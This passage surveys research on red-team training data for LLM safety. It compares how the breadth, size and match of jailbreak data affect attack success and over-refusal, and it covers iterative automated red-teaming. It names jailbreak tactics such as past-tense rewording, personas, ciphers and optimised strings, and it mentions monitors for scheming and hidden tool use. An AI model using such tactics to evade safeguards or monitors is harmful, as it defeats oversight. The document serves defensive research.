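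Broad data sets are usually large, and more examples can help even if they are all alike. To separate the effect of breadth from that of size, an experiment has to keep the number of examples fixed, for instance by comparing 3,000 prompts that use one tactic with 3,000 that use six. The broader set then has only 500 examples of each tactic, so breadth could do harm if a model needs more than 500 to learn a tactic.

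### Narrowing one kind of breadth at a time

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, generated red-team data that were broad in all three ways and then narrowed them in one way at a time. They started with 14 categories of harm. For each category, a version of Llama-3.1-8B without the usual safeguards generated scenarios and people who might appear in them, with occupations, personalities and life stories. It also generated acquaintances for these people, which led to harms outside the 14 categories. The model then wrote harmful requests in each person's voice, so a politician's requests sound different from a hacker's.

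The researchers removed requests that a safety classifier labeled harmless and requests worded too much like others in the set. GPT-4o-mini wrote answers that explain what is harmful about each request and offer constructive guidance. The resulting dataset, TRIDENT-Core, has 26,311 examples. For TRIDENT-Edge, which has 18,773, they disguised the requests with six jailbreak methods: ciphers, computer code, less common languages, the past tense, personas, and ReNeLLM, which combines paraphrases, misspellings and structural changes.

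TRIDENT-Core covers kinds of harm more evenly than the six existing data sets that Wu and colleagues compared it with. When GPT-4o-mini sorted its requests into 100 kinds of malicious intent, the distribution had an entropy of 6.21 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 74 kinds. The existing sets had between 5.08 and 5.56 bits, equivalent to 34 to 47 kinds.

To test breadth of tactics, the team made three versions of the same set of requests. The first disguised every request by putting it in the past tense, the second disguised every request with ReNeLLM, and the third disguised each request with one of the six methods. All three versions had the same number of examples and covered the same kinds of harm. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each version and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o-mini gave the model's answer the highest of five harm ratings.

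| Test set | No safety training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| XSTest, in the past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, with personas | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

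The AdvBench results fit the idea that models learn surface features. Training on past-tense prompts gave no protection against personas, while training on all six methods gave a lot. But personas are one of the six, so most of that gain may come from having seen them in training. On the DAN and JailbreakV sets, which consist of jailbreaks from other sources, training on the six methods lowered attack success by only 5 or 6 points compared with ReNeLLM alone. Some of the advantage may also not come from breadth, because the team kept a rewrite for TRIDENT-Edge only if it had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, and they describe no such filter for the other two versions.

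Wu and colleagues tested breadth of wording by making two narrow versions of TRIDENT-Core. In one, a language model rewrote the requests in simpler vocabulary. For the other, they selected requests that resembled one another. Averaged over seven test sets, attacks succeeded 27% of the time without safety training, 19% after training on 3,000 examples of either narrow version, and 12% after training on the same number with the original requests. Varied wording therefore accounts for nearly half of the improvement. The selected requests may also have covered fewer kinds of harm, since requests that share words tend to share a subject, but this is less of a problem for the rewritten ones.

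The test of harm categories compared training on two of the 14 categories with training on all 14, using requests of similar length. Both made the model safer in every category. Training on two categories worked slightly better for those two and worse for the rest, as one would expect if refusal only partly carries over to other kinds of harm.

A comparison of whole data sets, also with 3,000 examples from each, gives less support for breadth. Of the existing sets, AART and ATTAQ have the least varied wording on most measures and the least even spread of intents. Yet HarmBench attacks succeeded 2% of the time against the model trained on AART and 1% against the one trained on ATTAQ. The rate was also 2% after training on TRIDENT-Edge, but 13% after TRIDENT-Core, the broadest set in wording and intent. On the persona version of AdvBench, TRIDENT-Edge did better than AART and ATTAQ (9% against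 15% and 19%). A narrow set can evidently teach a model to refuse plain requests as well as a much broader one of the same size, perhaps because its prompts are closer to those in the test.

### More examples or more variety

The strongest evidence that quantity matters more than variety comes from *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a data set called Egida by applying 20 attack styles to 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public sources, which gave 61,830 prompts including the plain versions. They divided the data so that no topic or attack style appeared in both training and testing.

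They trained two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with DPO. For each model, they used only prompts it had answered unsafely, and paired its unsafe answer with a safe one from Mistral 7B or Phi 3. Each model had between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs. In *More is Less*, pairing an answer from another source with the model's own made DPO less safe, so that result evidently doesn't hold everywhere.

Training on all the pairs lowered attack success by 10% to 30% (apparently percentage points). For three of the four models, most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept improving steadily. The Llama models responded much more strongly than the Qwen models, and after 1,000 pairs the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

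The team then trained on between one and six topics, and on between one and 12 attack styles. More variety helped in some cases but made no significant difference overall, and the number of examples had a stronger effect. If the more varied training sets were also larger, their size would account for some of the apparent benefit of variety, so unequal sizes can't easily explain why variety made no significant difference. Noise in the measurements could hide a modest effect, though. The automatic judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, agreed with human raters on 78% of the answers the raters were willing to classify.

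This seems to contradict the tactic experiment in *TRIDENT*, but the starting models may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model they describe as unaligned, whereas Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues started with chat models that had already been through extensive preference training. Such a model can already refuse many kinds of harmful request. It may only need to learn to refuse disguised requests too, and examples of one disguise may be enough for that. The two experiments also differ in the training algorithm and in how they selected prompts, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as running the same variety experiment on the base and chat versions of one model.

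More examples can also make a model refuse too much. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured this on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The refusal rate stayed fairly stable for three models, but for the 70-billion-parameter Llama it rose above 20% with close to 4,000 pairs. In another experiment, with data from other sources, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35% of the prompts in the main set and 70% of those in a harder subset after 50,000 examples. The large Qwen model's refusal rate hardly changed even with 100,000. A developer who keeps adding red-team data because attack success is still falling could easily miss a rise in refusals of harmless prompts.

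### Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks

WildJailbreak offers a less expensive way to get broad red-team data, and its results help explain why breadth works. To build the dataset, researchers searched logs of real chatbot conversations for attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and used GPT-4 to identify the tactics (*WildTeaming at Scale*, 2024). They found about 105,000 instances, which they grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics. Language models then combined two to seven of these tactics at a time to disguise harmful requests.

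The finished data set has 262,000 prompts with answers, divided into four kinds. Two are plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are answered with refusals. The other two are harmless counterparts to these, which get helpful answers. The harmless counterparts to jailbreaks use the same convoluted style, with fictional settings and instructions to ignore earlier rules, but ask for something innocent.

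The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with SFT on 300,000 everyday examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The first three columns show how often attacks succeeded. The last shows how often each model refused harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak.

| Safety examples added | HarmBench | DAN | WildJailbreak | Harmless, jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
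| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain prompts, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless counterparts | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| All harmful prompts, no harmless ones | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on plain harmful requests barely protects the model against WildJailbreak's attacks, and training on jailbreaks leaves it fairly willing to answer plain harmful requests. The second result makes sense if the model has learned to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, since a plain request doesn't look like one. It would be odd if the model treated a jailbreak as a harder version of the same request.

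The harmless counterparts provide more direct evidence for this. The model trained on jailbreaks alone refused more than half of the harmless prompts in the same style. Adding harmless counterparts nearly eliminated these refusals, as expected. It also cut attack success on DAN from 44.3% to 16.0%, even though DAN's jailbreaks come from another source and the added examples contained no attacks or refusals. When some prompts in a style should be refused and others answered, the model can't decide by style and has to use what the prompt asks for, which also works on jailbreaks in an unfamiliar style.

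These training sets probably differed in size, but that can't explain the main pattern. The full mixture contained about 50,000 examples of each kind, so if the researchers made the smaller sets by leaving kinds out, the sets in the table ranged from about 50,000 to 200,000 examples. With only 20,000 examples in total, drawn from all four kinds, attack success was 6.9% on HarmBench, 22.3% on DAN and 4.3% on WildJailbreak. The DAN rate is far lower than after training on plain prompts alone or jailbreaks alone. Using ten times as many examples lowered the rates to those in the table's last row.

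Ordinary tests of over-refusal would have missed the problem with the jailbreak-only data. The model trained on that data refused 7.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are short and plain, while the model trained without safety examples refused 8.4%. A developer who adds new attack tactics to the training data should therefore test over-refusal on harmless prompts that use the same tactics.

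Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, by contrast, advise against mixing safe requests into the training data. They applied a small amount of DPO to models that could already answer harmless requests, so the advice may be right for a few thousand pairs. It looks risky for larger amounts, given what happened to their 8-billion-parameter Llama after training on 50,000.

### Variety without new prompts

Some training algorithms create variety without new red-team prompts. Latent adversarial training adds a vector to the model's internal activations while the model processes a plain harmful request. The algorithm chooses a vector that would make the model comply, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Earlier versions typically used one such vector at a time, often to push the model towards a fixed harmful answer.

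Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, proposed using many vectors that change the model's behaviour in different ways. For each vector $v_k$, they compute the average change $c_k$ that it causes in a deeper layer over a batch of harmful prompts. The algorithm then looks for the set of vectors that maximises

$$\|C\|_*, \qquad C = [c_1, c_2, \dots, c_K]$$

where $\|C\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. It grows when the changes are large and when they point in different directions. Two changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Some of the resulting vectors made the model answer in code, others in another language or in character.

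To test whether this variety matters, Chen and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same refusal objective, changing only the vectors: none, one aimed at a fixed harmful answer, all 512 varied vectors, or the 64 of these that differed most from one another. Training with 64 vectors worked as well as training with 512, and both made the model substantially more robust than a single vector did. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes mainly from variety and that the number of vectors matters little.

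The first half of that conclusion needs another comparison. The experiment shows that the remaining 448 vectors add nothing, but it doesn't test 64 similar vectors. If those worked just as well, the benefit would come from having more than one vector, or from dropping the fixed harmful answer, which happened at the same time.

Results on unfamiliar attacks give some support for variety. The 1,000 harmful requests in the training data came from sources of mostly plain prompts, yet the method did well against CodeChameleon, an attack that hides a request in code. On Qwen, it reduced the average harmfulness score under this attack from 23.3 to 6.3 out of 100, while four other latent training methods left the score between 18.9 and 20.2.

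This variety doesn't seem to require more over-refusal. The refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 5.6% to 12.5% for Qwen and from 10.0% to 19.5% for Llama-3-8B, but training with a single targeted vector raised it to 21.5% and 38.4%. For Mistral-7B, the two methods were nearly equal, at 4.2% and 4.7%. However, Chen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, separate from the test prompts, so the refusal rate could be higher on other kinds of harmless requests.

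### Failures that no one anticipated

Even broad data may not prepare a model for a kind of failure its developers didn't anticipate. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (May 2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* using monitors, which are classifiers that label a conversation safe or unsafe. Monitors don't write answers, so the results apply to chat models only by analogy.

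The researchers trained a Gemma 2 9B monitor on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. It then caught 83% of the conversations in which an assistant tried to control the user, 46% of the jailbreaks, 3% of the cases in which an assistant hid its use of tools, and none of the insecure code.

Adding examples of one kind of failure sometimes helped monitors catch another, but often because the two were similar. To separate the effect of similarity from the benefit of variety, Feng and colleagues left out one kind of failure at a time and trained a single monitor on the other six together. They also trained six monitors, each on the original data plus one of the six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. Similarity between two kinds of failure can help in both cases, but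 only the single monitor learns from all six at once.

The single monitor did much better on hidden tool use and on scheming, in which an assistant notices it is being tested and plans to behave badly later. The two approaches gave similar results on most of the other failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

The single monitor trains on more examples than any of the six, so quantity rather than variety could account for some of its advantage where it did better. But the comparison also puts it at a disadvantage, because it is allowed to flag only 1% of safe conversations. Each of the six is allowed to flag 1%, so together they can flag up to 6% if they make different mistakes. If the six had a stricter threshold, set so that together they also flagged 1%, the comparison might show a benefit from variety on some of the failures where it now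 shows almost none.

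## How closely the data match the model's failures

Two sets of red-team data can be equally large and varied but teach a model very different amounts. One set may contain prompts that get harmful answers from the model being trained, while the other contains prompts it already refuses. The first set has more specificity, meaning it more closely matches that model's failures.

This should matter because of how the loss functions work. Suppose that a model can only refuse or comply, and that it refuses a prompt with probability $p$. When SFT trains it on a refusal, the push towards refusing is proportional to $1-p$. A prompt that the model refuses 10% of the time therefore pushes 90 times as hard as one that it refuses 99% of the time. With DPO, the model likewise learns little from pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. With PPO, it learns nothing about safety from a prompt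 if every sampled answer is a refusal with the same score. Prompts that the model already refuses reliably can therefore teach it little, though they may still keep it from forgetting how to refuse them.

### Prompts that defeat the model

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, compared prompts that defeat a model with prompts that don't. They started with harmful answers to 100 requests and had a diffusion language model write 1,000 prompts per request that could plausibly have come before those answers. A diffusion model can do this because it can fill a gap anywhere in a text, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. The researchers tried the prompts on the model they wanted to train and kept the 16 that worked best. The paper says in one place that they ranked prompts by how harmful a judge found the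 model's answer, and in another by how likely the prompt made the harmful answer. Both rankings favour prompts that defeat the model.

The training algorithm then makes these prompts harder still. Leaving out the weights on its terms, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $x$ is a generated prompt, $y$ the harmful answer, and $\delta$ a change to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. As in latent adversarial training, the model learns to refuse despite the worst $\delta$ that the algorithm can find, but here $\delta$ alters the input instead of activations deeper in the model. The KL term keeps the model close to its original behaviour in everyday conversations. This algorithm, continuous adversarial training (CAT), already existed. Hu and colleagues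 call its combination with the generated prompts distributional adversarial training (DAT).

To test the selection step, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either the best 16 or the worst 16 of the 1,000 prompts. They measured robustness as one minus the success rate of an attack that uses new prompts from the same diffusion method, and counted a request as broken if any of its prompts worked. At equal compliance on XSTest, robustness was 78% with the best 16 prompts and 39% with the worst 16. Training on a single good prompt per request gave 46%.

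The test used 100 harmful requests, so the 39-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, and the choice of requests is unlikely to explain it. The evidence that one good prompt beats 16 bad ones is much weaker, because that gap is 7 points with a standard error of about 7.

The 16 worst of the 1,000 prompts may also have been bad in more than one way. Hu and colleagues mention that the generated prompts vary in linguistic quality, and some of these 16 could be garbled or have little to do with the harmful answer. Clear, harmful requests that the model refuses would be a better comparison, and they might do better than 39%.

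The model that reached 78% also over-refused a lot. It complied with only about 40% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 66% before training. In the paper's main results, a DAT model that complied with 46% had a robustness of 68%.

(Hu and colleagues also prove that training on the diffusion model's prompts approximates training on all the natural prompts that lead to harmful answers, provided that the diffusion model imitates those prompts well. The theorem is about prompts as the diffusion model writes them, though, and keeping the best 16 of 1,000 changes the distribution. If anything, the experiment supports picking out failures, which the theorem doesn't cover.)

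The main results come close to a factorial design, because the researchers also trained a model on the selected prompts without the perturbations $\delta$. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Best-of-N makes many random changes to a prompt's spelling and capitalisation, and inpainting is the diffusion attack.

| Training | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five attacks | Compliance on XSTest |
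|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT without the generated prompts | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Generated prompts without perturbations | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Both (DAT) | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

If a request counts as broken when any of the five attacks succeeds, the perturbations lower attack success by 12 points without the generated prompts and by 52 points with them, an interaction of 40 points. Part of this interaction comes from the measure, since fixing one weakness barely lowers the success rate while another remains. In the columns for single attacks, which are more informative, the prompts stop most of the inpainting attacks and the perturbations stop the misspellings. The first row also isn't quite a proper control, because that model had no extra training of any kind.

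Training on prompts that defeat the model isn't always enough. MixAT, a rival method, combines perturbations with character strings optimised against a model, but inpainting attacks still succeeded on 77% of requests against Llama trained this way. Hu and colleagues argue that such strings exploit the quirks of one model, while their own prompts resemble natural text and tend to defeat many models. That is plausible, but the comparison favours DAT, which trained on prompts from the same source as the inpainting attack. The other four attacks succeeded on 1% to 4% of requests against MixAT and 0% to 8% against DAT.

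### Answers that match the model

A developer can also fit the answers to the model without changing the prompts. Coalson, Sohler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* as part of a new training method. Their algorithm finds the direction in the model's internal activations that contributes most to refusal, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse harmful prompts without it. It repeats this up to ten times, each time blocking all the directions found so far, so that the model ends up with several independent ways to refuse.

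The researchers usually trained the model on 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, with answers that the model itself had written before training. For comparison, they trained Gemma-2-2B on fixed answers from other sources. Llama-3-8B had written the answers to harmful prompts and to harmless prompts that look harmful, and the rest came with a public data set. Training on Gemma's own answers led to "46.8% lower" attack success, averaged over four attacks, and 5.6% higher compliance with harmless requests.

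The 46.8% is almost certainly a relative reduction. Attack success was 54.8% before the training and 1.7% after it. If the figure were in percentage points, the fixed answers would have left attack success at 48.5%, hardly better than no defence, although every other defence in the comparison brought it below 5%. The paper also reports an "80.2% lower" rate for another change, which would be strange in percentage points for a model that started at 54.8%. A relative reduction of 46.8% means a drop from about 3.2% to 1.7%, a difference of three requests in 200. That agrees with the finding in *More is Less* that DPO works better on a model's own answers, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

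Coalson and colleagues discarded any answer to a harmful prompt that wasn't a refusal, so the model could already refuse every harmful prompt it trained on. Plain SFT on these prompts would have taught it very little, but their algorithm cut attack success by 53 points. It made the easy prompts hard by blocking the directions the model relied on to refuse. The perturbations in CAT do something similar. An algorithm can therefore supply some of the specificity that the data lack, but not all of it, since CAT alone left 88% of the requests vulnerable to inpainting.

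### Preference data collected for another purpose

A large preference dataset can also contain almost nothing about the failures a developer later tests for. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first ran SFT on the preferred answers, then ran PPO and DPO separately from each resulting model. They tested five things that the labellers had not been specifically asked to judge.

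| Measure | Change from the original model | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | No clear change with PPO or DPO | Small rise in SFT, then a small fall |
| Agreement with stereotypes | From below 40% to above 80% with both | SFT |
| Failure to call a wrong action wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Accuracy on questions that invite false answers | Down 25%, averaged over PPO and DPO | SFT |
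| Leaks of private information | Up 12%, averaged over PPO and DPO | PPO and DPO |

The averages seem to be relative changes, because the paper's summary gives a 31% improvement on the third measure, which is the relative fall from 56.8% to the midpoint of the two results.

On these measures, PPO and DPO produce results that are much closer to each other than to the goal of safety. Scores for recognising wrong actions change by more than 16 points under each algorithm but end only 2 points apart, and both algorithms make the models much more likely to endorse stereotypes. Replacing PPO with DPO would therefore do little to improve these results.

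Some of the agreement between PPO and DPO comes from SFT, though, which caused most of the change in stereotyping and truthfulness before PPO or DPO began. The learning rate for the two largest models was also only $2\times10^{-8}$ in both PPO and DPO, a fiftieth of what Janiak and colleagues used for DPO, so the two algorithms may have changed the models too little for their results to diverge. The privacy result is better evidence that the algorithms respond similarly to the data, because most of that change came after SFT.

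The toxicity result shows how the same comparisons can increase toxicity in one training stage and reduce it in another. About 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic by an automatic measure, and SFT trained the models to imitate the preferred answers. The rejected answers were highly toxic more often, at 8.6%, so the preference stage pushed the models toward less toxic answers.

The one apparent improvement, on the ethics test, may only show that the models had become more likely to say yes. Every prompt in that test describes a wrong action and asks whether it is wrong, so the right answer is always yes. Yes is also always the biased answer in the stereotype test, so a model more likely to say yes would improve on the ethics test and get worse on the stereotype test, which is what happened. Li and colleagues explain the stereotyping by suggesting that the helpfulness comparisons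 taught the models to agree with users, which would explain the ethics result equally well. Testing the models on harmless actions, for which the right answer is no, would show whether they had learned to distinguish those from wrong ones.

The comparisons include Anthropic's red-team data, but none of the five tests uses jailbreaks, so the experiment can't show that such data fail to make a model refuse harmful requests. It does show that, with either algorithm, training on general preferences about helpfulness and harm doesn't necessarily help with a more specific failure.

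### How far targeted examples reach

The obvious remedy for a failure is to add examples of it to the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found a failure simple enough to test this remedy cleanly. Many models that refused a harmful request answered it when it was reworded as a question about the past. With up to 20 rewordings of each of 100 requests, attack success on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%, as judged by GPT-4. It reached 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% on Llama-3-8B, both of which had refused all the direct requests. A single rewording worked 57% of the time on GPT-4o, which is a fairer comparison because each direct request was tried only once.

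R2D2, a model trained against optimised strings of characters, did worst, at 98%. Its red-team data closely matched one kind of failure but evidently did nothing to prevent this one.

Rewording the requests as questions about the future was less effective, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude. The researchers suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. These results fit both explanations. The first concerns which requests the training data cover, and the second concerns what a model learned in pretraining.

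To repair the failure, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with the same short refusal. They tested it on 50 other requests. They kept the number of refusals the same and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in from roughly 900 to 19,000.

| Refusals in the training data | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal |
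|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack, even on subjects that the model had not trained on. However, the versions that blocked nearly every attack refused at least 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, and the version that refused few of them still let a quarter of the attacks through. Larger and more varied refusal data might improve this trade-off, as the researchers expect. The over-refusal test doesn't specifically use harmless questions about the past, though the WildJailbreak results suggest that this training is most likely to make the model refuse those.

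The experiment tested the repaired models only on direct and past-tense requests. The repair may not work against other disguises, because in *TRIDENT*, training on past-tense prompts alone did not protect against personas.

Restricting the harm instead of the attack might seem to make the problem easier, since a developer would only need to stop a model from helping with one thing. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, chose bomb-making. They used a strict standard, counting an answer as a failure only if it gave usable instructions that went well beyond Wikipedia. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 known attacks on many kinds of harm, including bomb-making, and mixed in ordinary data to limit over-refusal. Then they tested three versions with different shares of attack data:

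| Share of attack data | Known jailbreaks | Automated attacker | Hand-written request | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.4% | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 11% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| 15% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 16% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The fine-tuning stopped all 321 known jailbreaks and every prompt the automated attacker wrote. Wang and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the automated attacker's prompts are much like those in the training data. The hand-written request, which approached the subject indirectly and didn't look like a typical jailbreak, still worked on all three versions. The percentages in that column come from ten answers per model, which is enough to show that the weakness survived but not that more attack data made it worse. The version with the most attack data withstood the optimised strings, although it gave one borderline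 answer, and the researchers think a better-tuned search might have broken it.

So a narrow goal did not make the red-team data much easier to collect. People can ask about a single forbidden subject in a great many ways, and the 3,725 attacks evidently missed some. The fine-tuned model was not the only one with this gap. Variants of the same hand-written request worked at least 20% of the time on all seven commercial models in the study, including GPT-4o and three versions of Claude 3. Adding that request to the training data might well have stopped it, as the past-tense examples stopped past-tense requests, but a person had to find it first.

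## Updating the red-team data as attacks and models change

Once models refuse the request that got past the defence against bomb-making questions, attackers will look for another. Developers therefore collect red-team data repeatedly. They attack the current model, gather the prompts that worked, label them or pair them with better answers, retrain the model, and attack the new version.

A fixed set of prompts loses value as training goes on, because the model comes to refuse most of them, and prompts that it already refuses teach it little. With updating, each round adds prompts that defeat the latest version:

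$$D_{t+1} = D_t \cup A(\theta_t)$$

Here $D_t$ is the red-team data in round $t$, $\theta_t$ is the model after training on them, and $A(\theta_t)$ is the labelled prompts that attackers find against that model. If the data are fixed, $D_t$ is the same in every round.

An updated set is larger than a fixed one because it grows every round. It usually becomes broader too, since old tactics stop working and attackers have to try new ones. It also matches the current model's failures more closely. If a model trained on the updated set is safer, any of these differences could be the reason. Comparing it with a fixed set of the same size rules out quantity, but the two sets still differ in both breadth and how closely they match the model's failures.

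### Rounds of human red-teaming

Bai and colleagues retrained their models every week in 2022 but added only helpfulness comparisons. Meta did update the red-team data for Llama 2-Chat, which it released in 2023. *MART* (Ge et al., 2023) reports that more than 350 people wrote 14 batches of prompts over several months. On an adversarial test set that Ge and colleagues wrote, human raters judged 4.2% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat's answers unsafe, compared with 5.7% for ChatGPT and 5.6% for GPT-4. Llama 2-Chat was evidently hard to attack for its time, but the comparison doesn't include a version trained on one large batch of prompts, so it can't show how much the repeated rounds contributed.

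### What a second round of attacks found

In MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming), a language model does most of the red team's work. The attacker and the target both started as the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on about 3,900 everyday examples. They also wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts and set aside roughly 700 of them for testing.

In each round, the attacker receives a prompt that worked earlier and writes similar ones. The target answers them, and two reward models score each answer for safety and helpfulness. The attacker then trains on the prompts that got unsafe answers, and the target trains on the answers that scored well on both counts, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

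The table shows how often the target's answers were unsafe according to the safety reward model. The prompts in the first two rows stayed the same throughout, while the attacker wrote new ones for every round.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's red-team prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
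| The attacker's new prompts | | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Between the first and second rounds, the unsafe rate on both fixed sets fell by about a third, but the attacker's new prompts worked slightly more often. A developer who looked only at the fixed sets would have thought the model was quickly becoming safe. In the second round, 1,000 new prompts would have exposed about 320 failures, while 1,000 fixed test prompts would have exposed about 100.

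By the fourth round, only a tenth of the attacker's prompts worked. Ge and colleagues stopped there because they could no longer collect enough useful training data. The target may have become robust to attacks in general, or only to the kinds of prompts this attacker wrote. The last round halved the attacker's success rate but hardly changed the results on Anthropic's prompts, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. Ge and colleagues expected that further progress would need human red-teamers or other kinds of attack.

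MART's rule for choosing training data also weakens the main advantage of updating. The target doesn't train on a prompt when its answer is unsafe, because there is no good answer to imitate. Suppose that it answers a prompt safely with probability $p$ and that the team samples one answer. The prompt enters the training data with probability $p$, and SFT then pushes the model towards the safe answer in proportion to $1-p$, so the average push is proportional to

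$$p(1-p)$$

A red-team prompt's average push on the target model during training is largest, at 0.25, when the prompt defeats the model half the time. It falls to 0.09 for a prompt that defeats the model 90% of the time, and the model learns nothing from a prompt that always works.

The researchers partly avoided this problem in two rounds. In the first, they put a safety instruction in front of the prompts to get more good answers, then trained on those answers. In the last, they sampled several answers to each prompt. With ten samples, for instance, a prompt that the target answers safely 10% of the time would yield at least one safe answer 65% of the time.

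The total improvement in safety depends on how it is measured. Unsafe answers on the team's test set fell by 85% when scored by the safety reward model, but the team had also used that model to select the training data. Human raters found a drop of about 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Helpfulness on everyday requests fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds.

Ge and colleagues compared their attacker with two others. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) optimises a string of characters to append to a harmful request. It produced the most unsafe answers in the first round but lost its effect once the target had trained on its prompts, probably because the odd strings are easy to recognise. The other attacker was a language model that received examples of successful prompts but whose weights never changed. It found the fewest failures, and training against it improved the target's safety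 least. This is some evidence for training the attacker, but both of these methods also wrote new prompts each round, so neither is a fixed-data control. The study also did not include a target trained on an equal number of prompts from a single round.

An attacker that imitates its own successes may keep repeating the same few ideas. *Rainbow Teaming*, which appeared a few months later, prevents this with a grid that has a cell for each combination of features such as risk category and attack style. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, the program picks a prompt from the grid and a cell to fill. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's combination, the target answers it, and a judge helps decide whether the new prompt should go in the cell. A prompt about planning a robbery, for example, might need only small changes to become one about hacking.

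The grid guarantees variety among the categories the developers thought of, but the program can't add categories. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) acknowledges this limitation, and also that the grid's size limits how many prompts a run can produce, although a single run can yield hundreds. Running the search again after training would find new failures within the same categories, but not the kind that Feng and colleagues tested, which nobody had listed in advance.

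### Equal amounts of updated and static data

The cleanest test of updating the data comes from natural language inference, a task unrelated to safety in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a given sentence follows from it. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used only ten passages, so that a model could improve quickly and many rounds of updating would fit into a few weeks.

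Three groups of crowdworkers wrote sentences about the passages. The first group worked without a model. The second saw the predictions of a model that never changed and earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled it. The third had the same task and bonus, but the researchers retrained the model after every round on all the data collected so far. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds, or 11,000 per group. After other workers checked the labels, 7,684 sentences remained from the group without a model, 7,102 from the group with the static model and 6,911 from the group with the updated model.

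The updated and static conditions started with the same model, so the difference between them comes from updating. The updated condition had slightly fewer examples. The researchers trained final models on each data set with five seeds and tested them on 979 sentences that experts had written without trying to fool any model.

Ordinary sentences gave the best results for the first four rounds, but the adversarial ones later overtook them. After 20 rounds, the model trained on updated adversarial data reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that model's accuracy was about 79%. The model trained on static adversarial data scored between the two, and both differences were significant. Human accuracy was 93.2%.

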